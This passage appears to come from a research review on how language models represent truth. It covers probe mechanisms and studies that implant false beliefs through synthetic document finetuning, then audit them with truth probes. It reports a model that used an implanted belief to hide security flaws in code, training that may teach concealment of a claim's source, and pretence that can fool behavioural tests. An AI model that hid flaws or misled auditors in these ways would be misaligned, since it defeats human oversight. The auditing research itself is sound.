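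A probe that follows the views of a character the model is playing may still help an auditor predict what the model will say next in that role, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model would still treat the same claim as true after the role ended.

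## Mathematical models and training studies: how stored facts can produce a truth direction

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why its activations should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the network retrieves the attribute it has stored for a subject and compares it with the attribute in the text, so that its activations differ depending on whether the two match. They worked this out in a transformer small enough to analyse by hand, then looked for similar behaviour in larger models.

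### Why predicting text might involve tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near true statements and false ones near false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can raise the probability of "flat" and so predict the text better.

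To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a set of articles with 112,276 mentions of events, each labelled by whether the text presents the event as a fact. They took about 71,000 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, from 2,913 articles. Only 2.09% were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent.

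This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels don't measure whether statements are true. The annotators judged each event from the text alone. If an article correctly reports that a planned attack never happened, the attack counts as certainly false. The check shows that events that did not happen cluster in the same articles. False statements may well cluster too, but we can't test that with this corpus.

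### A world of four-token sequences

Real text contains many cues that correlate with truth, such as writing style. Ravfogel and colleagues removed these cues by building an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the generator makes both attributes correct, and otherwise it draws both at random.

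A model that has memorised g but ignores the first pair can give "Tokyo" a probability of only about ρ. A model that checks whether the first pair is correct can tell almost for certain which kind of sequence it is reading. When there are many possible attributes, this check lowers the average loss in predicting y′ by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

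### How a true pair cancels

The model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed has one attention layer and no MLP, and its attention averages equally over the current position and all earlier ones. Each token z has an input vector e(z) and an output vector u(z), and the activation's component along u(z) sets the score for z as the next token. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The facts are in the value matrix W, which transforms each token's vector before attention adds it to the residual stream. After training, W has roughly this effect:

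W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

The four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. Each subject therefore adds its stored attribute and subtracts itself, and each attribute adds its subject and subtracts itself. W acts as a key-value memory like the one proposed for MLP layers, but it is part of the attention.

Any position that attends to both x and y receives the sum of the two, which is

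ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

Suppose all four coefficients equal 1. For the true pair "France Paris", the sum is

−e(France) + e(France) + u(Paris) − u(Paris) = 0

For the false pair "France Rome", it is

−e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome)

Nothing cancels here, so the sum of the four orthogonal vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 4. With other coefficients, a true pair may not cancel completely, but the squared length for a false pair is still greater by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

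### Why the mechanism needs normalisation

A difference in length is not yet a truth direction, because the remainders for false pairs point in different directions. The remainder for "Italy Paris" is the exact opposite of the one for "France Rome". The activation at this stage is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. Along any direction, the scores for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as the scores for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

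Normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers apply around their layers, solves this by dividing the activation by its length. At the position of y, the activation also contains e(y) and a vector p that marks the second position in every sequence. The remainder enters at half strength, because attention averages over two tokens. Leaving out some further position terms, which cancel when their coefficients match, the squared lengths are

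- true pair: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- false pair: 1 + 1 + ¼ × 4 = 3

Before the division, the component along p is 1 in both cases. After it, the component is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a true pair and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a false one. A threshold of 0.64 separates every true pair from every false one, so p serves as the truth direction.

The same cancellation affects the prediction of y′. After "France Paris Japan", the first pair cancels completely, so "Tokyo" has the highest score. After "France Rome Japan", u(Paris) remains and "Paris" ties with "Tokyo". The activation vector is also longer, so normalisation shrinks both scores. The model therefore gives the correct y′ a higher probability after a true pair than after a false one, which lowers its loss if true statements occur together.

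### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three steps of gradient descent can produce nearly all of this structure in a simplified version of the model. The first step links each subject to its attribute. The second step strengthens the attribute and subtracts the subject, because normalisation would cancel a change that only lengthened the activation. The third step, which comes from predicting y′, adds the links that start from the attributes.

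They then trained a one-layer model without fixing its attention or its token vectors, using 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. Within 1,000 batches, it predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true sequences, but it was just as confident of that attribute after a false pair. A linear probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on about a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. The model's confidence after false pairs dropped at about the same time. As the analysis predicts, probes on the activations before normalisation did no better than chance.

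The truth direction appeared later when 99.9% of sequences were true. When all of them were true, it appeared only in the model with fixed attention. Ravfogel and colleagues traced this difference to attention. If every sequence is true, the first pair does not help predict y′, so a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore it. The cancellation therefore comes from learning facts under normalisation, while the mixture of true and false text leads the network to keep attending to earlier statements.

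Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, describe an even earlier stage, in which their simplified model learned which answers suit a relation, regardless of the subject. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name some capital, not necessarily Paris. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts either in its attention value matrices or in its MLP, so attention is only one place a real network could store them.

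Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order of learning in small transformers with MLP layers, trained on CounterFact sentences paired by truth value. By the end of training, the last layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But they trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and did not test whether the direction carried over to other relations, as it would have to if it encoded truth in general.

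In a large model trained on web text, the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues gave saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, a series of true or false statements followed by one to complete. They measured how often each version produced the correct word and how well a probe predicted whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
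| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

They suggest that the overlap arises because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. That is plausible, but these averages don't show whether the model stored any given fact before its activations began to reflect whether statements of it were true. Following individual facts would be a better test, and Elhelo and colleagues did this with OLMo 3's answers. Some of their tasks required the model to produce the answer, for example by filling in a blank. Of the facts it had come to answer reliably in these tasks, it could verify 76% to 94%, depending on the task, by the point that a common store of facts would predict. The figure was 63% to 70% for tasks where it chose from given options.

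The second phase may not be stable either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of OLMo 3 examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance rose and fell repeatedly during training, while accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions stayed steady. They measured answers rather than activations, so the truth direction might have been stable while the model's use of the examples changed. Even so, a model can keep its stored facts while it alternates between judging what is true and what sounds true.

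### Tests on Llama

The co-occurrence hypothesis also predicts that false statements should make a trained model less likely to complete the next statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the correct language was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. Even if the model was only continuing a pattern of wrong answers, it would have to compare the sentences with its stored facts to recognise that pattern, much as the hypothesis suggests.

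A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues steered the model along the difference of means at layer 11, the correct language tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore influences recall in Llama, but the experiment doesn't show that the network computes it by cancellation.

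### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most texts repeated the same misconception, the model would store it and treat the correct answer as false. The false attributes are also random, whereas real errors tend to follow patterns.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows that this second simplification matters. He trained transformers on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, then measured how much probability the correct solution received compared with all the errors his generator could produce. A model that simply matched the frequencies in the data would give the correct solution 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%. In larger models, errors that followed a learnable rule lowered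 the correct solution's share from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it, although the correct solution still received more probability than the particular error that the rule selected. Krestnikov did not test whether the models had a truth direction. But if a false belief is systematic enough for a network to learn, a mechanism that compares text with learned associations could easily classify it as true.

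The toy model also has only one relation and no negation. Its cancellation detects whether a subject and an attribute match, so "The capital of France is not Paris" would count as a match even though the sentence is false. A real network needs a further step to handle negation.

A real network also doesn't have to store its facts in a matrix like W. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that stored facts in the subjects' input vectors and used its MLP only to select the attribute being asked about. When they gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the same MLP recalled a new set of facts without retraining. Such a network could still compare stored and observed attributes, because the comparison needs only a predicted attribute, wherever the prediction comes from.

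### A truth axis in small language models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by Francesco Karim Vicidomini, allows a rough comparison with real models, all of them with fewer than four billion weights. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", recorded the activations at the full stop, and subtracted one from the other. The truth axis is the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Someone has to know which sentence is true to write the pairs, but finding the axis requires no further labels except one to decide which end means "true". These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

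| Statements | Single axis | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 CounterFact pairs | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model could complete only 32% of a sample of the CounterFact facts. If it has no stored attribute for a subject, it has nothing to compare with the text, so we would expect the weaker separation on CounterFact. A better test would divide the CounterFact pairs into facts the model can and can't complete, since the two sets in the table also differ in other ways.

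Vicidomini goes further and argues that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model knows the facts less well, because the gap between the axis and the probe widens. But the gap widens only from 0.051 to 0.062, an increase smaller than the sampling error of a single score on 250 pairs, which Vicidomini puts at about 0.022. The preprint also reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as the models know more facts, but in its figures for the Granite and Gemma models the gap grows. The much larger gap on the mixed set probably comes from fitting one axis to different kinds of statement, as Vicidomini also suggests.

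At the layer where the axis worked best, attention's contribution separated true from false better than the MLP's did in all 14 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention scored 0.845 and the MLP 0.734. The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so anything at that position that distinguishes them must have arrived through attention. The result is therefore not clear support for the attention-only toy model, since attention might compute the comparison there or copy the result from an earlier position. In four out of five runs of a three-layer toy model, Ravfogel and colleagues saw the network compare the pair at y and then copy the result to x′.

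The MLP seems to work against the axis. In 13 of the 14 models, its contribution pointed towards "true" at the best layer and towards "false" one layer later. In Phi-2, it pointed towards "false" at both layers. The switch is partly due to how the axis was measured, because Vicidomini had fitted it to activations that already included the MLP's contribution. When he fitted it without that contribution, the MLP generally opposed the axis at the best layer too.

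Switching off the MLPs in the three layers after the best one improved the separation in all nine models he tested, by between 0.05 and 0.21. But removing only the part of an MLP layer's output that lay along the axis improved it by 0.014 on average. So the MLP's output along the axis directly reduces the separation only slightly, and most of the later decline must have other causes. The MLP's contribution here also weakens the truth signal, whereas the subtraction in the toy model creates it.

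Studies have also found little sign of the toy model's difference in length. Vicidomini measured the length of the activations within the plane of the two leading directions, and it barely separated true from false, scoring 0.54 to 0.56. This doesn't rule out a difference in the rest of the vector. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compared correct and incorrect continuations in six models and found that their activations first diverged in direction, over many middle layers. Marín notes that some of this divergence may reflect the network adjusting to whichever word it has to continue from. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers.

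The toy model's specific mechanism therefore probably doesn't explain truth directions in large models. The more general idea, that a network compares a statement with an answer of its own, fits the evidence better. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appear in early to middle layers for statements that require only recall, but much later for arithmetic and counting. We would expect this if the network must find its answer before comparing it with the statement. The finding also suggests that the answer can be either stored or calculated.

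### What a truth reading would depend on

If this account is right, a truth reading depends on stored associations but is not itself stored with any one of them. In the toy model, the direction p is the same for every fact and contains nothing about France, but the reading for "France Paris" depends on what W stores about France and Paris. Changing those weights can therefore change that reading without changing p or the readings for unrelated pairs.

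The mechanism also shows how a model could lose the ability to recall a fact but still recognise it. W stores the link between France and Paris twice, once in each direction. If we delete only the link from France to Paris, by setting β₁ to 0 for France, the model can no longer produce "Paris". But the remainder for "France Paris" has a squared length of 1, while the remainder for "France Rome" has a squared length of 3. At the position of the attribute, the components along p are then 1/√2.25, or about 0.67, and 1/√2.75, or about 0.60, so the true statement is still above the 0.64 threshold and the false one is still below it. This is one possible reason the models that Elhelo and colleagues studied could still verify a fact after losing the components they needed to recall it.

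Now suppose we replace the link instead, so that France leads to Rome, and leave the links from the two cities as they were. The remainders become

- "France Rome": e(Italy) − e(France)
- "France Paris": u(Rome) − u(Paris)

Both have a squared length of 2, halfway between the original values for a true pair and a false one. The edited model would answer "Rome", but its truth direction would no longer distinguish the new capital from the old one.

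## Combined experiments: changing what a model was taught, then reading its truth direction

If a truth reading depends on what a model's weights associate with a subject, teaching the model something false about that subject should change the readings for related statements. Researchers have tested this by training a false claim into a model and then applying a truth probe. They have also stated the claim in the prompt, which changes the model's activations but not its weights. Comparing the two shows how closely truth readings follow what is in the weights, and whether a model will maintain a claim that the probe classifies as true.

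### Teaching a false claim with synthetic documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tested SDF on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and several other models. They started from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and summarised it as a set of key facts. For each key fact, they had a language model

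1. list kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles;
2. turn each kind into specific ideas;
3. write several documents for each idea;
4. revise every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

They then fine-tuned the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. Training adjusts whichever trainable weights help the model predict documents that treat the claim as true, so the researchers don't choose where in the model the claim is stored.

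Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if its behaviour is consistent with the claim in many contexts. They used four behavioural tests: a multiple-choice question about details of the claim, a choice between the false claim and the true one, an open-ended question, and a question that fully describes a world matching each claim and asks which is more likely to be real. Scores on the last test fell as the claims became less plausible. For example, after training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when given both descriptions.

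To test whether the activations had changed too, they computed a difference-of-means direction in a middle layer of Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish–English translations. Used as a probe, this direction classified statements about cities and numbers with an average accuracy of 95%. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims, each completed with either the true or the false answer. Overall, the false versions received higher truth scores than the true ones, and a similar probe gave the same result in Llama.

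The probe was trained on translations, which have nothing to do with gravity, so SDF had moved the implanted claims along a direction that already separated true from false statements on other topics. This result is direct evidence that changing a model's weights can change its truth readings, although it doesn't show which of the changed weights are responsible.

### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* tested implanted claims more thoroughly, using a measure it calls belief depth. A deep belief is general, meaning that the model uses it in related tasks. It is robust, meaning that it survives scrutiny and argument. And the model represents it internally in the same way as things it learned in ordinary training. The study used 24 false claims, divided by how plausible they were:

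| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data end | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

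The experimenters implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. For SDF, they finetuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Adding the web pages made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For AlphaEdit, which alters chosen MLP weights, they split each universe context into single-sentence edits.

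To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. If a model had been taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask it to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompted and SDF models usually applied the false claims, except for some egregious ones, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

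The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because its designers intended it to replace one answer with another, not to handle claims with many parts. Sentences short enough to edit cleanly often left out the context that connected one edit to the next. Adding more versions of each edit did not help. The poor results may therefore be due as much to the complexity of the claims as to the choice of where to edit.

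The variety of the documents helps explain why SDF did better, but the size of the change to the weights does not. Paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on tests of indirect consequences. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar advantage for varied examples when they taught a model invented facts. Even training that added only a rank-one change to each matrix it adapted, the same form of change that ROME makes to a single matrix, implanted claims reliably after ten passes through the documents.

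To test how firmly the models held the implanted claim, the experimenters told them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. SDF models usually kept the claim, while prompted models often gave it up. For example, when asked about the Kansas vote after being told it had learned something false, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model still said it had passed by 52% to 48%.

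Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also had almost no effect on its belief in SDF claims. A fictional web search that returned a detailed account of the truth did lead models to reject the claims. But when the search returned a detailed account of the false claim instead, the unmodified Llama model tended to accept it. So the result reflects how readily models accept authoritative text, and is weak evidence that the implanted beliefs were shallow.

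### Claims that read as true but do not last

For the internal test, the experimenters trained a logistic-regression probe at layer 35 of each edited model, using 200 true and false statements about which categories things such as airlines and plants belong to. They applied the probe to questions about the implanted claim, completed with either the false answer or the correct one. They counted a question towards the implanted belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Random classifications would meet both conditions a quarter of the time.

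Prompting and SDF both scored highly for all but the most egregious claims. *Believe It or Not* describes these two methods as fooling the standard probe, but does not say this of AlphaEdit. When the experimenters rewrote the questions as ordinary conversations, SDF and prompting had more moderate scores. The probe also made more mistakes on the unmodified model in that format, so these lower scores are hard to interpret.

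The standard probe classified the prompted claims as true, but the model often abandoned them when someone challenged it. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so a probe result of "true" doesn't by itself establish that a model has learned a claim in a lasting way.

The persuasive prompt was still in place when the experimenters took the reading, and Schouten and colleagues had already found that a supporting premise makes a statement read as more likely to be true. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the model had represented the prompted claim as false all along. When the experimenters repeated the probe test after warning the models that they had learned something false, the readings for prompted claims fell further than those for SDF claims, much as the models' answers had. An auditor would miss the difference between the two methods in a single reading, but would see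 some of it by repeating the reading after a warning like this.

### Probes trained on implanted claims

A standard probe checks only the direction that separates ordinary true and false statements, so it could miss another direction along which implanted falsehoods differ from genuine knowledge. To look for one, the experimenters used what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 more subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe on layer-15 activations for 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every subject.

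The probe's training data labelled the implanted falsehoods as false, so the probe could learn any feature that set them apart. Including true implanted claims made this harder, because a probe that only detected traces of synthetic documents would wrongly classify the true claims as false too.

The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they detected none of the SDF claims about events after the model's training cutoff and missed three of the five about events shortly before it. When the experimenters removed the true implanted claims from the probes' training data, the probes got better at detecting the claims about events before the cutoff, but they still often classified two of them as true.

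This pattern fits the idea that a truth reading comes from comparing a statement with what the model has already stored. Llama 3.1 8B had no record of later events to contradict the synthetic documents, but it had learned much that conflicts with an inverse cube law, and fine-tuning may not have removed all of it.

However, the fact that an implanted claim can be distinguished from genuine knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves it. A person can remember that several facts came from the same book without doubting any of them. SDF could leave a similar trace of where a claim came from, perhaps because the documents use unusual words or because the model learned from them recently.

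The experimenters examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Some of the features behind the probe's "false" classifications responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios. Features associated with normal or conventional things pushed the probe towards "true", and the synthetic documents contained many more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may therefore have detected that the documents described a claim as unexpected, rather than that the model treated it as untrue.

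*Believe It or Not* describes the most plausible SDF claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but the experiment shows only that a direction learned from 59 subjects did not separate the two on the sixtieth. A probe trained on more subjects might separate them, and a nonlinear probe might detect a difference that no single direction captures.

### Effects on other statements

If someone became convinced that a new dwarf planet had been found, they would also expect textbooks to change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, examined whether truth readings for such consequences change after SDF. It covered three egregious claims in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, using a difference-of-means probe trained on translations and their negations. For each claim, the experiment included 20 statements that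 the claim would make more likely, such as "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences", and their negations. The table gives the average probability of truth according to the probe, before and after SDF:

| Implanted claim | Model | Claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
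| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

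The implanted claim always became more probable, but in the 8B model its consequences became more probable only in the arithmetic case. In the cake and dwarf planet cases, the readings for consequences and for their negations both fell slightly, whereas a coherent change of belief should move them in opposite directions. In the 3B model, the change spread to consequences more consistently, but readings for unrelated control statements also changed, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath. Those control readings mostly stayed the same in the 8B model.

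The probe gave the false claim about the dwarf planet a probability of 0.85 in the 8B model even before SDF. Astronomers do discover such objects, so the probe may have picked up the claim's plausibility. The rise to 0.94 after SDF is therefore poor evidence that the model went from disbelief to belief.

The study also reports that training a model on a false claim weakens its general ability to tell truth from falsehood. The test used 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the 8B model, the gap between the average readings for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted claim. In the 3B model, it fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Training the 8B model on ordinary conversations did not reduce the gap, and refitting the probe after SDF did not restore it.

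But training the 8B model on mathematics problems reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements to 0.75, about as much as training on false claims did, so the cause may be unfamiliar training text rather than falsehood. SDF documents about true claims would make a better control. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more errors. With averages of 0.70 for true statements and 0.03 for false ones, the probe might still rank every true statement above every false one.

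### Looking for signs of falsity in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined SDF with prompting. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any claim placed in the tag as its own knowledge, without separate training for each one. They tested it on new claims and counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

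These models could simply have learned to follow the tag without mentioning it. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in a middle layer into scores for words:

scores = U · norm(Jℓ hℓ)

Here hℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and Jℓ is a matrix that estimates how activations at that layer affect the final layer. The rescaling "norm" and the output matrix U, which are the network's usual last steps, turn the result into word scores. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in these scores while the model processed an answer. Unlike a truth probe, this falsity readout needs no labelled statements.

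The original model had a high falsity readout when the tag contained a false claim. An ordinary SDF model also had a high readout for false claims it had not learned, but a low readout for the one it had learned. The new model had a low readout for any claim in the tag, whether true or false, which suggests it didn't internally represent the false ones as false.

The low readout does not prove that the model believes the claim, because the lens detects only what the network represents in a form close to words. SDF documents present their claims as true, so training on them might make words like "false" less likely without changing the model's assessment. Consistent with this, the trained models had lower readouts than the original model even for false statements outside the tag. Despite its low readout, the new model also gave way more often than ordinary SDF models did when a user cited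 authorities against the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim and never named the prompt as their source. A judge checked both the written reasoning and the answer. Scores rose on several tests, but they warn that the training also made those scores harder to trust. The reward was nearly the same as their main measure of belief, so the model could improve by learning to hide where the claim came from. The falsity readout remained low. It is a more independent check because it was not part of the reward, although training a model to avoid certain remarks could also affect the words that the lens detects.

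Sutradhar and Roger also found more evidence that SDF has wider side effects. They asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single SDF claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell real from fictional, while the model trained on thousands of tagged claims kept most of it.

### Whether internal readings can detect pretence

A model can pass many of the behavioural tests by pretending to believe a claim. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' tests when its system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. It still scored almost 100% when the prompt also warned the model that it had learned something false. There was no reason to think that either prompt had changed the model's belief about honey.

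Acting on a claim doesn't prove that a model believes it, either. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to teach a model that human reviewers ignore any code after a certain comment. When instructed to hide security flaws in code, the model sometimes used the comment to conceal them. But when it saw descriptions of a world where the claim was true and one where it was false, it almost always identified the claim as false.

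*Believe It or Not* offers some behavioural evidence that SDF produces more than pretence. A model told to pretend did badly once the experimenters also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. When false answers could cause real harm, the pretending model gave fewer of them than SDF models did for subtle claims and for events before the end of the training data. A warning that the training documents were false barely reduced belief in plausible claims. By contrast, a model trained on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend stopped asserting the claims once the experimenters removed those instructions.

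These results make it less likely that SDF simply teaches a role, but a model that pretended consistently enough would still pass every behavioural test. Internal readings might help if the model's ordinary assessment remains visible while it plays a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with characters such as Charles Darwin, using claims that people accepted at the time but that are now known to be false. They put the probe's scores on a common scale:

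calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is the score for a claim, and m_false and m_true are the average scores for ordinary false and true statements. On the resulting scale, 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05 on this scale, although the model played the part convincingly. Prompting alone also had little effect.

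The role affected the readings. False claims that the character would have accepted scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. More intensive character training also raised the score by 0.12 and led the model to defend the character's false beliefs in 62% of challenges. The challenges did not ask the model to step out of character, so it may have defended these beliefs because it was playing the role rather than because it held them.

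Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger change in a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The truth probe's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in this model. This suggests that a truth probe can distinguish some changes in what a model treats as true from changes only in what it will say.

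Internal readings therefore only partly resolve the pretence objection. Role-play barely moved the truth reading in Llama 3.3 70B, but persuasive prompts made false claims read as true in the same model, possibly because they presented the claims as established fact, while the role-play prompts assigned a character. The falsity readout separated ordinary prompting from SDF in Qwen3-8B, but it might miss disbelief that the model isn't close to putting into words. When the suspected pretence comes from a prompt, an auditor can remove the prompt and take the reading again. The auditor can't do this when training has built the pretence into the weights, and Cooney found that lie-detection probes also do worse on such models.

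The results for each method are below. The figures for the last three rows come from Sturgeon and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Effect on weights | Truth reading | Behaviour under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | None | True on the standard probe for most claims, but falls when the prompt asks for scrutiny | Often abandons the claim |
| AlphaEdit | Changes chosen MLP weights | Not among the methods reported to fool the standard probe | Usually fails to maintain the claim |
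| SDF | Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim | True on the standard probe for most claims; adversarial probes detect all but the most plausible | Usually keeps the claim, except for some egregious ones |
| SDF with the claim in a tag | One round of fine-tuning on many claims, with no further change for a new claim | Low falsity readout; no standard truth probe | Gives way more often than ordinary SDF models |
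| Fine-tuning on answers in character | Fine-tuning on 300 examples | Rises by 0.05 | Defends 14% of claims |
| More intensive character training | Several stages of fine-tuning | Rises by 0.12 | Defends 62% of claims |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples | Rises by 0.28 for falsehoods about atrocities | Defends 56% of claims from a wider set |

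## Conceptual arguments: what would make an internal state a belief

Even if researchers knew every weight that recall of a fact depends on, and had a direction that separated true statements from false ones without error, they would still need an argument that either one is a belief. Most philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains this as an attitude, such as hoping, doubting or believing, towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, and one person may doubt it while another believes it. For a state of a network to be the belief that Paris is the capital of France, it would have to concern that proposition and amount to taking it to be true.

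### Standing beliefs and passing judgements

Someone who finds plaid ties hideous holds that belief even when asleep or thinking about something else. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and call it occurrent while the thought is in mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this distinction fits well with the view that beliefs are representations. On that view, a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when something activates it. A language model's weights seem to match the description of standing beliefs, and its activations that of occurrent ones. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, similarly suggested that in earlier neural networks, connection strengths and learning history explain standing beliefs, while the current pattern of activation explains occurrent ones.

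A stored association is not enough to make a belief. A language model can complete "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B" with "Baker Street", and presumably it stores this link in much the same way as the link from France to Paris. Yet few people who know the address believe that a detective lived there. Finding the weights that produce "Baker Street" would therefore let us identify what the model associates with Holmes, but not whether it treats the association as fact or fiction.

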